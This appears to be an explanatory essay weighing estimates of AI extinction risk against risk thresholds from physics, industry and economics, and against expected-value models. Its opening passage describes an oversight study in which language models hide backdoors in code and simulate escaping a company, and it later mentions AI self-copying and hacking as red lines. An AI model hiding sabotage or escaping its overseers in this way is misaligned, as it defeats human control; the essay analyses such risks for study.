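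The calculation comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote with three of his students. It concerns a plan for controlling AI systems that are smarter than people, in which a weaker AI that people trust supervises a stronger one. Engels and colleagues set language models against each other in four games where a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini".

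- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge has to pick the right answer after hearing two models argue for opposite ones.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malfunction in a program and another inspects it.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months, and a third model narrates the story and decides whether it got out.

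They gave each model separate ratings as Guard and Houdini, on the scale chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

The Guard wins half its games when the ratings are equal and 1 in 11 when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against each model's score on a public leaderboard, which they used as a rough measure of general ability, and fitted lines to show how skill at each game rises with that ability.

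In the last step, a trusted model (the first Guard) checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, until the chain reaches the system people are worried about. Every check has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and a chain of three checks that each work 80% of the time succeeds about 51% of the time. For a final system 400 leaderboard points above the first Guard, the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames.

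The paper's main text doesn't give 90% as the value of the Compton constant. The figure presumably comes from the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames, which it matches. Using the failure rate in Debate would have given 48%, which isn't reassuring either, since a judge guessing at random is right half the time.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge the limits of what the games show. The models deceived because the researchers told them to, and many of the hidden malfunctions would have been obvious to a person. Describing an escape in a story is also much easier than carrying one out. They say their method would estimate the real probability only when applied in more realistic settings.

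The 90% is the chance that a system escapes if someone builds one that far ahead of its overseers and relies on this one method of control. Even if that figure is sound, it is not the chance of extinction in the next ten years. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds such a system and controls it only this way within a decade, a 90% chance that the system then escapes, and a 25% chance that an escape kills everyone. The chance of extinction is then about 11%, so a Compton constant of 90% is compatible with extinction estimates of around 10%.

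The constant also applies to a single attempt. If companies repeat the attempt at intervals of τ, and any failure is permanent, the time until control has a 50% chance of having been lost is

t = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

For p = 10%, this is 6.6 attempts. For the limit of three in a million that Compton reportedly set for the first atomic test, it is about 230,000. Engels and colleagues give Compton's limit as three in 100,000, which is ten times the figure in the original report.

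Tegmark hopes that a figure agreed on by several companies would create the political will for international safety rules. In asteroid defence, three centres similarly calculate impact probabilities separately and compare them. But those centres share observations and well-tested physics, and gain nothing from a low estimate. AI companies would choose their own games, and the choice between Debate and Wargames alone can nearly double the figure.

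### Where the 10% comes from

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the industry's leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, which became the most quoted estimate of the year.

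Unusually, Hubinger's estimate names both an outcome and a period. Most others leave one of them vague:

- Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, says 10% to 20% for extinction.
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said 25%, but for things going "really, really badly".
- Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, says somewhere between 5% and 50%, according to Russell in Handelsblatt (2026).
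- Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the same week, gave no percentage. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term. Christiano said that most people could die if that happened, which would be terrible but would not be extinction.

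Surveys are older and give lower figures. In one survey of 738 AI experts, the median estimated chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome was 5%, according to *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024). The question gave human extinction only as an example of such an outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked each respondent one of three more specific questions to try to find out what they had in mind. The questions covered any future advance in AI, a failure to control it, and the next 100 years. All three combined extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so someone who expects machines to rule over living humans could give the same answer as someone who expects everyone to die.

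The most detailed forecasting exercise dates from late 2022, before ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 forecasters and experts about threats to humanity by 2100. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that, of the groups surveyed, specialists in existential risk gave the highest median probability of extinction by AI, 4.75%, and that individual answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%.

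### 10% in ten years against each threshold

Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. With 8 billion people alive, that is 84 million expected deaths in the first year. That risk would roughly double people's average yearly chance of dying.

The table uses 1.05% for thresholds that apply per year and 10% for those that apply to a single event or project. The last column shows the highest ten-year estimate that would stay within each threshold.

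| Threshold | What it applies to | How far 10% in ten years exceeds it | Ten-year risk that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid warning: 1% | One possible impact, whatever the period | 10 times | 1 in 100 |
| HSE's limit for a member of the public: 1 in 10,000 | One person's risk of death, per year | About 100 times | 1 in 1,000 |
| Compton's reported limit: 3 in a million | One bomb test | About 33,000 times | 3 in a million |
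| Russell's threshold: 1 in 100 million | Extinction by AI, per year | About 1 million times | 1 in 10 million |
| Kent's first ceiling, with today's population: 1 in 8 billion | One whole experiment | 800 million times | 1 in 8 billion |
| HSE's 50-death limit, scaled in proportion to deaths: 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | One industrial site, per year | About 8 billion times | 1 in 80 billion |
| Kent's second ceiling: 10⁻¹⁵ | One experiment, per year | About 10¹³ times | 10⁻¹⁴ |
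| Kent's third ceiling: 10⁻²² | One experiment, per year | About 10²⁰ times | 10⁻²¹ |

The first row is much less strict than the others. By the standards of asteroid defence, governments should be getting formal notices about AI and making emergency plans, but nobody would have to stop building it. The asteroid rules also rely on new observations that soon push the probability towards 0% or 100%, whereas an estimate of AI risk based on opinion could stay at 10% for years.

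HSE's limit for individuals is the most useful row for anyone who distrusts extrapolating from small accidents to large ones, because it doesn't depend on whether a billion deaths are more than a thousand times as bad as a million. It limits the risk of death that one person may impose on another, and HSE classes any higher risk as unacceptable. Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times the limit.

Compton's limit is the most lenient in the table for a danger to the whole world, and he set it during a war. AI developers also say they are in a race they can't leave. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that Starr developed the first methods of risk analysis during an arms race with the Soviet Union, but did not use the race to justify accepting more risk.

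Much lower estimates still exceed most of the thresholds in the table. The median estimate of 4.75% by 2100 is about 0.06% a year, one seventeenth of Hubinger's rate but still six times HSE's limit for individuals and over 60,000 times Russell's threshold. If Hubinger's estimate is 1,000 times too high, the ten-year risk is 1 in 10,000. That would meet the first two thresholds in the table but would be about 33 times Compton's limit and 1,000 times Russell's.

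### One model or all of them

Hubinger's estimate covers every AI system that any company might build in the next ten years, whereas most of the thresholds apply to one project. A company could fairly object that its latest model accounts for only a small part of the total risk.

Suppose that companies release 200 frontier models over the decade and that each is equally dangerous. A total risk of 10% then means about 1 in 1,900 for each model, which is still about 180 times Compton's limit. Russell's threshold would also have to be divided among models if it covers all AI, as his comparison with asteroids implies. With 20 models a year, each could carry a risk of at most 1 in 2 billion. If each were allowed the full 1 in 100 million, the total would be twenty times what Russell thinks people would accept.

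The risk is also unlikely to be the same every year. If it doubled each year and still came to 10% over the decade, it would start at about 1 in 10,000 and finish at about 5%. In the first year, a company could truthfully say that the year's risk was a hundredth of the average. That risk would still be roughly at HSE's limit for individuals and 10,000 times Russell's threshold. Anyone who waited until the yearly risk reached 1% would have only about three years left to act.

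Small changes in wording can also change the implied yearly risk. Shendruk paraphrases Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", and a 10% risk over that shorter period would more than double the yearly rate.

### The objection that nobody has measured anything

Shendruk calls such an estimate "a hunch with a percent sign". A forecast of rain draws on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of flights, but AI has never caused an extinction. She thinks asking more people doesn't help, because it only combines many baseless numbers into one. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge or models that make their hunches about AI extinction better than anyone else's. Hinton partly agrees. He has said that anybody who offers such a probability is "just making a wild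 guess", but he offers one himself, and in September he called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable".

The critics are right that 10% is not a measurement, and the table's ratios shouldn't be treated as measurements either. Collider physicists also had no past catastrophes to count, but they had established theory and billions of years of natural collisions to work from. For AI, the closest thing to a calculation so far is a set of games between chatbots. Averaging many guesses can cancel out individual errors but can't remove ignorance that all the experts share, and answers ranging from 0% to 75% within one group of experts suggest that kind of ignorance.

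The objection that nobody can estimate the risk doesn't support a low number. Axios explains that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. If it means only "somewhere between 0.1% and 50%", the bottom of that range just meets HSE's limit for individuals and is more than 300 times Compton's limit. To pass Russell's threshold, the true risk would have to be a million times lower than Hubinger thinks, and anyone who makes this objection can't also be confident that it is that low.

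Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the event is badly defined. In standard risk analysis, he notes, risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Warnings about AI tend to leave all three vague. If an AI helps somebody make a deadly virus, the direct hazard is the virus, which epidemiologists understand better than people who test language models do. If AI only makes the virus arrive some years sooner, Benthall thinks the sensible response is to strengthen public health and the law against anyone who might make one. He also asks which outcomes could be "similarly bad" to extinction.

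This is a good argument for splitting the estimate into steps, as biosecurity researchers do for laboratory escapes. An expert on viruses could then dispute one step without judging the whole. Splitting the estimate would also separate the risk that AI adds from the risk that would exist anyway, which a single 10% can't do. The argument works less well for the scenario that worries Hubinger and Christiano most, where an AI system acts on its own, because the AI itself is then the hazard. Benthall thinks social scientists should approach that scenario by studying how some groups of people have come to dominate others. That might help, but it seems unlikely to yield a probability anywhere near as precise as 1 in 100 million.

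In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball is more interested in who gets believed than in the probabilities. He finds it odd that journalists assumed the people building AI must know best, and argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. Hubinger's employer was weeks from selling shares to the public, and some people took his post for marketing. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, or for Russell. But Ball is right that knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone an expert on how societies collapse.

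### Putting the burden on the developer

Russell replies that the developer should have to show that the risk is below the threshold before going ahead, as the makers of medicines and aircraft must. If nobody can say what the risk is, the developer has not met this requirement. Russell made the same demand in a written statement to US senators.

In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), Russell illustrates this with an imaginary aviation industry that breeds giant birds instead of building machines. The regulator finds that in tests the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and asks the breeders to prove the birds are safe. Russell says AI companies complain that they can't make confident statements about their systems' safety, so regulation would hand victory to China. He answers that this results from the technology they chose and isn't the human race's problem. He would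 prefer systems built from parts that engineers understand and can analyse, like those of a nuclear power plant.

This reply answers Shendruk's objection fairly well. Such a ceiling applies to what the developer can demonstrate, so it doesn't matter whether Hubinger's 10% has any basis. It also fits how society treats other imposed risks, where whoever creates the danger has to produce the safety case.

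However, no one knows how to demonstrate a risk as low as 1 in 100 million a year for a highly capable AI system. A developer who thought there was a 5% chance that its safety case was flawed would have to show that, even if it was, the chance of extinction over ten years was below 1 in 500,000. In practice, Russell's rule would forbid such systems until someone found a different way to build them. Russell seems content with that. He signed a 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely, and told Handelsblatt that the acceptable level of extinction risk would presumably be "zero", which no proof could establish. Whether the benefits of AI would justify a weaker rule is a separate question.

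The rule also needs a condition for when it applies. Otherwise, anybody could halt any project by imagining a disaster and demanding proof that it won't happen. For AI, the expert estimates can provide that condition. They can't establish that the risk is 10%, but when many well-informed people, including some whose companies profit from AI, think extinction is a real possibility, it is reasonable to ask the developer for evidence. LeCun's disagreement is a reason to examine that evidence closely, but it would justify dropping the demand only if most of the field came to agree with him.

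The burden is easiest to meet for a weak system. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time weren't capable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios. A developer could rely on such a finding while it stayed true, but would need a new one for each more capable model.

Russell accepts that "safe" is hard to define for a system that people can use for almost anything. He told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, but his more practical proposal is a list of red lines. For example, an AI system must never copy itself without permission, break into other computers or advise terrorists on biological weapons, and its developer would have to prove in advance that it won't. A regulator could check for violations of rules like these, but not of a limit of 1 in 100 million. However, a system might obey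 every rule and still cause a catastrophe in a way that nobody had thought to prohibit, so the proof would leave the probability of extinction unknown.

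## Whether expected-value reasoning carries over to AI

Russell's rule puts the burden of proof on the developer and leaves out the good that AI might do. Expected-value reasoning counts both harm and benefit. For each option, you multiply the value of every possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. You then choose the option with the highest total. This requires a probability for each outcome, a value for each on a single scale, and a willingness to risk a loss for a large enough gain.

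Asteroid surveys meet these conditions fairly well. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of a book on four possible catastrophes, concludes that asteroids are the only one whose harms scientists can estimate objectively, by tracking the objects and studying past impacts. Finding a common scale is manageable because governments already decide how much to spend on safer roads to save a life. The trade is also easy to accept because a telescope costs money but endangers nobody.

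In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, an American appeals judge known for applying economics to law, considered a 2 km asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people and strike about once in 250,000 years. At $2 million a life, the loss would be $3 quadrillion, or an average of $12 billion a year, while spending on the problem was about $4 million a year. The average annual loss was 3,000 times the spending, so Posner could be badly wrong about the inputs and still be right that governments should spend more. Astronomers have since found most asteroids of that size, so the same calculation would give a much lower figure today.

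Expected-value reasoning is harder to apply to AI because experts disagree widely about the probabilities, and the possible gains and losses are both far larger than anything people normally put a price on. Some of those who would bear the risk may also gain very little.

### Posner's calculation for the collider

Posner applied the same method to RHIC. He valued the destruction of the Earth at $600 trillion by counting 6 billion deaths, doubling that number to allow for future lives, and assigning $50,000 to each life. He put the probability at 1 in 10 million a year and discounted future amounts by 3% a year.

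| Item | Value over ten years |
|---|---|
| Benefits, at $250 million a year | About $2.1 billion |
| Cost of the collider | $1.7 billion |
| Net benefit, ignoring the risk | About $400 million |
| Cost of the risk | About $500 million |
| Net benefit, counting the risk | About −$100 million |

On these figures, the collider was worth building only if one ignored the danger. But Parson shows how easily the answer changes. If the benefits were $200 million a year, the collider would barely cover its costs even with no risk, and Posner himself suspected that the true benefits were close to zero. If the risk is instead set at the CERN team's upper bound of 1 in 500 million a year, the cost of the risk falls to $10 million and the collider becomes worth building. With the smallest Brookhaven bound, the cost of the risk falls to $10,000.

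Posner's probability was also his own interpolation between the two teams' figures, which were upper bounds. He therefore treated the largest collider risk that the evidence allowed as a best estimate.

Posner arrived at $50,000 a life by cutting the usual value about a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive, and points out that people often overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar or dreaded. The cut also leads to the absurd result that Posner's 2 km asteroid, which kills a quarter of humanity, costs five times as much as the destruction of the Earth. At $2 million a life, the cost of the collider risk would be $20 billion instead of $500 million.

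Parson thinks the exercise is useful because it makes people ask what a collider is for, but doubts that such numbers could settle the decision. The only obvious way to remove the risk is to stop the research, so the choice depends on how much people value restraint compared with the pursuit of knowledge.

Posner also argued, more usefully for AI, that people in rich countries gain little from consuming more, so extra wealth is unlikely to justify extra catastrophic risk. Parson complains that Posner never made this argument precise, but the Stanford economist Charles Jones has since done so.

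### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises income by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so v is about 6. If AI made the economy grow by 10% a year, the society would start using it only if the risk was below 10% / 6, or about 1.7% a year.

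As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. The society should stop when v reaches g / δ. How soon that happens depends on γ, a number economists use for how quickly extra income loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare. When γ is 2, and c is income as a multiple of today's US average, Jones's assumptions make welfare equal to

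7 − 1/c

This is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The table shows the best policy when growth is 10% and the risk is 1% a year.

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in income | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the society never starts for any of these values of γ. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up". Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1.05% a year, so a society with γ = 2 would accept that risk for about four years and then stop.

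In a second version of the model, the society either takes a one-off risk of extinction from AI or carries on without AI, growing at 2% a year with a life expectancy of 100. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. In the columns with longer lives, AI also doubles life expectancy to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite income | Infinite income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
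| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite income would raise welfare only from 6 to 7, which would justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of losing everything. Ordinary growth would provide some of that gain anyway, which halves the maximum acceptable risk to 7.1%.

Longer lives make much more difference than higher incomes in Jones's model because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way extra income does. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year for time and another 1% for the chance of dying. Halving the death rate reduces the total discount from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more and justifies a 25% risk even without any growth.

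The 10% growth rate is an optimistic assumption about AI. If AI raised growth only to 4% a year, the highest acceptable risk under the same formula, with γ equal to 2, would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%.

But even the lowest figure in the table, 1.9%, is more than 6,000 times Compton's limit. The main reason is that population size cancels out of Jones's equations, since everyone who shares the risk also shares the growth. Kent's ceilings become stricter as the population rises, because a collider produces the same scientific results however many people it endangers.

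Jones doesn't claim to have found the right level of risk, and he leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Houlden's summary and extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), includes the option of a pause. The original code contained an error, and Houlden reported in August 2025 that, in the corrected version, a pause is the better option in some cases.

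### The case for accepting a high risk

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) centres on longer life. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI might cure ageing and most disease. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The average person alive now can expect about 40 more years. If people kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for good, they could expect about 1,400. Launching a superintelligence that kills everyone with probability x therefore raises life expectancy if

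(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. With a gain of only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

Most people would not value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He adjusts for this using a figure from health economics, but applying that figure to the simple model lowers the acceptable risk limit only to about 93%.

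The limit depends much more on how likely AI is to deliver the cure. If a superintelligence that spares humanity has a 10% chance of extending lives to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves them unchanged, the limit is 77%. If that chance is 1%, the limit falls to 25%.

A choice between launching now and never launching also leaves out the most obvious alternative, which is to wait. Bostrom therefore adds a model in which safety research steadily reduces the risk while people go on dying. Rearranging his formula gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

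p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1 in 40. The best time to launch is then when the risk has fallen to about 19% if research cuts it by 10% a year, or to 3.4% if research halves it every year.

These figures overstate the harm of a short wait. A death rate of 1 in 40 means 200 million deaths a year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The model's rate is higher because it gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, although many people are young and unlikely to die soon. With the actual death rate, the two launch points fall to about 6% and 1%, still far above the ceilings in other fields.

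Bostrom's more detailed models often favour reaching the necessary capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment while researchers study the finished system. He says his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

AI might also protect humanity from other disasters. Häggström (2025) reports in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI, partly for this reason. How strong this argument is depends on how dangerous the world would be without AI. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, analysts can go wrong by judging catastrophes one at a time, because removing one danger changes how much it is worth paying to remove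 another. By the same reasoning, if governments made pandemics and nuclear war much less likely, there would be less reason to accept Aaronson's 2%.

### Would the benefit justify certain deaths?

Critics told Kent that he had considered the harm a collider might do but not its benefits. He thought this was partly fair, but replied that a benefit can justify a risk only if it would also justify causing the expected number of deaths with certainty. By this reasoning, RHIC's benefits could not justify a risk with 120 expected deaths, because they would not have justified killing 120 people. Kent also distinguished between showing that a risk is negligible and showing that the benefits justify it, and noted that RHIC's defenders had argued only that the risk was negligible.

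This test works well on the economists' models because the two cases are equivalent in them. In Jones's model, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. His most cautious figure, 1.9%, is therefore equivalent to accepting about 150 million certain deaths in exchange for 10% growth, which few people would do. Under Bostrom's simple model, it would be acceptable to build a machine that was sure to kill 97% of humanity, as long as the remaining 240 million people lived for 1,400 years.

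Kent's test doesn't rule out every risky technology. More than a million people die on the roads each year, and hardly anyone wants to ban cars. Somebody might also accept many certain deaths to end ageing, which kills tens of millions of people every year. Arguments that rely only on faster growth or better products are the least likely to pass. A developer that justifies the risk by the prospect of a cure for ageing would need evidence that its AI is likely to find one, and that a safer system could not do so a few years later.

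### Counting future generations

The simplest calculation of the expected harm from AI counts only people alive today. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes how Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, decided to give up mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, doing so would surely be worthwhile, because 0.1% of the world's population is over eight million people.

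The 0.1% has to mean 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Reducing a 10% risk by a thousandth, to 9.99%, would save about 800,000 expected lives. Either reduction would justify a great deal of research, if mathematicians can achieve it.

Including future generations makes the stakes far larger. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. On that basis, Gowers's 0.1% amounts to 10 trillion lives in expectation, over a million times the figure for people alive today.

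Counting future generations also changes how long it is worth waiting. Delaying a cure for ageing and disease by a year would mean up to 62 million more deaths. If we count only people alive today, the delay must reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If we count 10¹⁶ future people, a reduction of 1 in 160 million is enough. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best on this view if they make extinction less likely. His 2026 paper deliberately leaves future generations for later work.

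In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects strongly to that choice and says Bostrom should take responsibility for which analysis he publishes first. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter defending the paper replied that concern for existing people can be one part of a fuller ethical view and is worth studying separately. That is a reasonable research method, but someone who reads only this part would get an answer that the rest of the analysis could reverse.

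Giving the future more weight doesn't always lower the acceptable risk. When Jones almost stops discounting the future and γ is 2, the highest acceptable risk for infinite income falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the highest acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer. This result assumes the only choice is between using AI now and never using it. If people could develop the same AI more safely in 50 years, nearly all of those future generations would still get the longer lives, and there would be little reason to take a 91% risk.

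Häggström has come to think that bringing future generations into arguments about AI is impractical and unnecessary. If AI might kill everyone now alive within a few years, he sees no need to argue about people who might live a million years from now. Gowers's calculation supports him, because eight million lives are enough to make the argument without counting future generations.

### When the expected loss is infinite

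In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman published a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. He showed that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite even when it is unlikely. This happens when the loss grows without limit as outcomes get worse, while the probability of those outcomes shrinks too slowly to offset it. Statisticians call a probability distribution that shrinks this slowly fat-tailed. Weitzman argued that fat tails are natural when people have few observations of a danger, because they can't be sure how extreme it might get.

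The table gives an invented example. It uses the welfare measure from Jones's model with γ = 2, so the loss is 1/c − 1 when a fraction c of income is left.

| Income left | Probability | Loss of welfare | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1/4 | 1 in 200 | 3 | 0.015 |
| 1/8 | 1 in 400 | 7 | 0.0175 |
| 1/16 | 1 in 800 | 15 | 0.0188 |

Each further row halves the probability and roughly doubles the loss, so it adds nearly 0.02 to the total. The total therefore grows without limit as rows are added, although the probability of any loss is only 2%. A society that took this total literally would give up almost everything it had to avoid the danger.

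The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and that the infinity disappears if losses have an upper limit. Extinction sets such a limit in Jones's model, where death has a value of zero and people today would lose 6 units. If no loss can exceed 6, the total in the example is only 0.055.

This reply removes the infinity, but the total now depends on the limit. Someone who counts future generations would set it far above 6. Most of the total then comes from the part of the distribution that people have the least evidence about, which for AI includes extinction.

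### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Very large stakes cause a similar problem even when they are finite. If 10¹⁶ lives depend on avoiding extinction, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million expected lives. Bostrom made a claim of this kind in 2013, and Häggström wrote that he would be extremely uneasy if politicians took it literally as a guide to policy. Supporters of almost any project could claim that it reduces the risk by that much, and no one could check.

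Nobody could live by expected-value calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. Häggström gives the example of crossing a street, which has some minuscule chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He puts the chance above 10⁻³⁰. Some estimates of how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies are so large that even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ means trillions of expected deaths.

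One response is to ignore any probability below some small level, but many risks below that level can add up to a large one. Calogero's one-in-a-trillion limit has the same weakness.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of weighing small chances of very large gains has an uncomfortable consequence. Suppose you are certain to win a prize, and can give up 1% of your current chance of winning in return for a vastly better prize. Each such trade looks good, but after 2,000 of them your chance of winning is about 1 in 500 million. To avoid this, you have to refuse one of the trades, however much better the prize, or accept inconsistent preferences.

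This is a serious objection to ruling out a collider because of a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. It is much weaker when the risk is 10%, or even 0.1%, because people routinely act on probabilities of that size when they buy insurance or wear a seat belt. Anyone who uses it to dismiss the risk of extinction from AI must first show that the probability is tiny. The objection applies better to claims about what a single researcher or small donation can achieve.

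### Avoiding the worst case

One way to decide without probabilities is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) that maximin can make sense when people can't assign probabilities, the worst outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it would not mean giving up too much. He does not recommend it for everyday decisions.

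Sunstein's conditions for using maximin exclude driving, because its risks are well known. This answers the usual objection that people who followed maximin would never get into a car, since the worst outcome is death. The scientists' case against building mirror bacteria fits his conditions closely.

The case against building advanced AI fits them less well. Giving up a cure for ageing would be an enormous loss if AI could provide one. Maximin also gives no way to choose between two options with the same worst outcome, and Aaronson and Bostrom both point out that humanity could destroy itself without AI. A supporter of maximin could reply that a delay gives up much less than a ban, and that extinction from AI is a more plausible worst case. But judging plausibility means using probabilities again, if only rough ones.

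### Who agreed to the risk?

Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out consent. A surgeon may not operate without the patient's permission, but a company that launches a superintelligence would impose its risks on 8 billion people, most of whom it had never asked.

Scientists have made decisions of this kind in private before. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) recounts how physicists at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in the 1970s considered whether their accelerator might create an unusually dense form of nuclear matter that would consume the Earth. A committee met behind closed doors and produced a one-page report in May 1979, about five years after the first experiments. Based on that report, the laboratory went ahead with an upgrade to collide heavier nuclei. The report never circulated widely, and when Kapusta asked the director's office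 for a copy, the office had no official record of one. The physicists had good theoretical reasons to think there was no danger, but outsiders could not have examined or challenged those reasons.

Häggström considers whether the medical rule of informed consent could apply to AI. If every person had a veto, one refusal would stop any project that affects everyone, and much of the technology that has made people richer would never have gone ahead. Without a veto, though, some people would face the risk without having agreed to it. He therefore asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed.

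A majority vote would still expose the minority to the risk, and the minority's interests may differ sharply from the majority's. Suppose AI would add 20 years to everyone's life. By Bostrom's formula, someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 80%, while a child with 70 years left should accept no more than 22%. Bostrom infers that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that giving priority to the worst off is a reason to hurry.

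Income makes a similar difference in Jones's model. With 10% growth and γ equal to 2, someone who consumes half the US average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. The formula doesn't work for the world's poorest people, because it gives life no value when consumption is below a seventh of the US average. It also assumes that everyone's income grows at the same rate. If most of the gains go to the owners of AI companies, poor people would bear the same risk for much less benefit.

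These calculations show what people should want if they care only about their own lifespan and income. Häggström doubts that many people think this way. He expects that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question outrageous rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He doesn't cite a survey, so this is a guess. Aaronson's 2% is one person's answer. Häggström won't give his own figure, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he puts at well over 10%.

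Kent suggested in 2002 that it would be interesting to find out whether people would accept Compton's three-in-a-million risk. A survey on AI could ask the same question, but it would have to specify the benefit, whether waiting would make AI safer, and whether the risk covers one model or all of them. If each new model carried Aaronson's 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases.

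## What AI companies and laws use in place of a probability limit

Aaronson could name a figure because he was speaking only for himself. The leading AI companies have set no such figure for their models and use capability thresholds instead. A developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and promises extra safeguards if the model has it.

### How a capability threshold works

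OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for models that significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for models that create a new kind of danger. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

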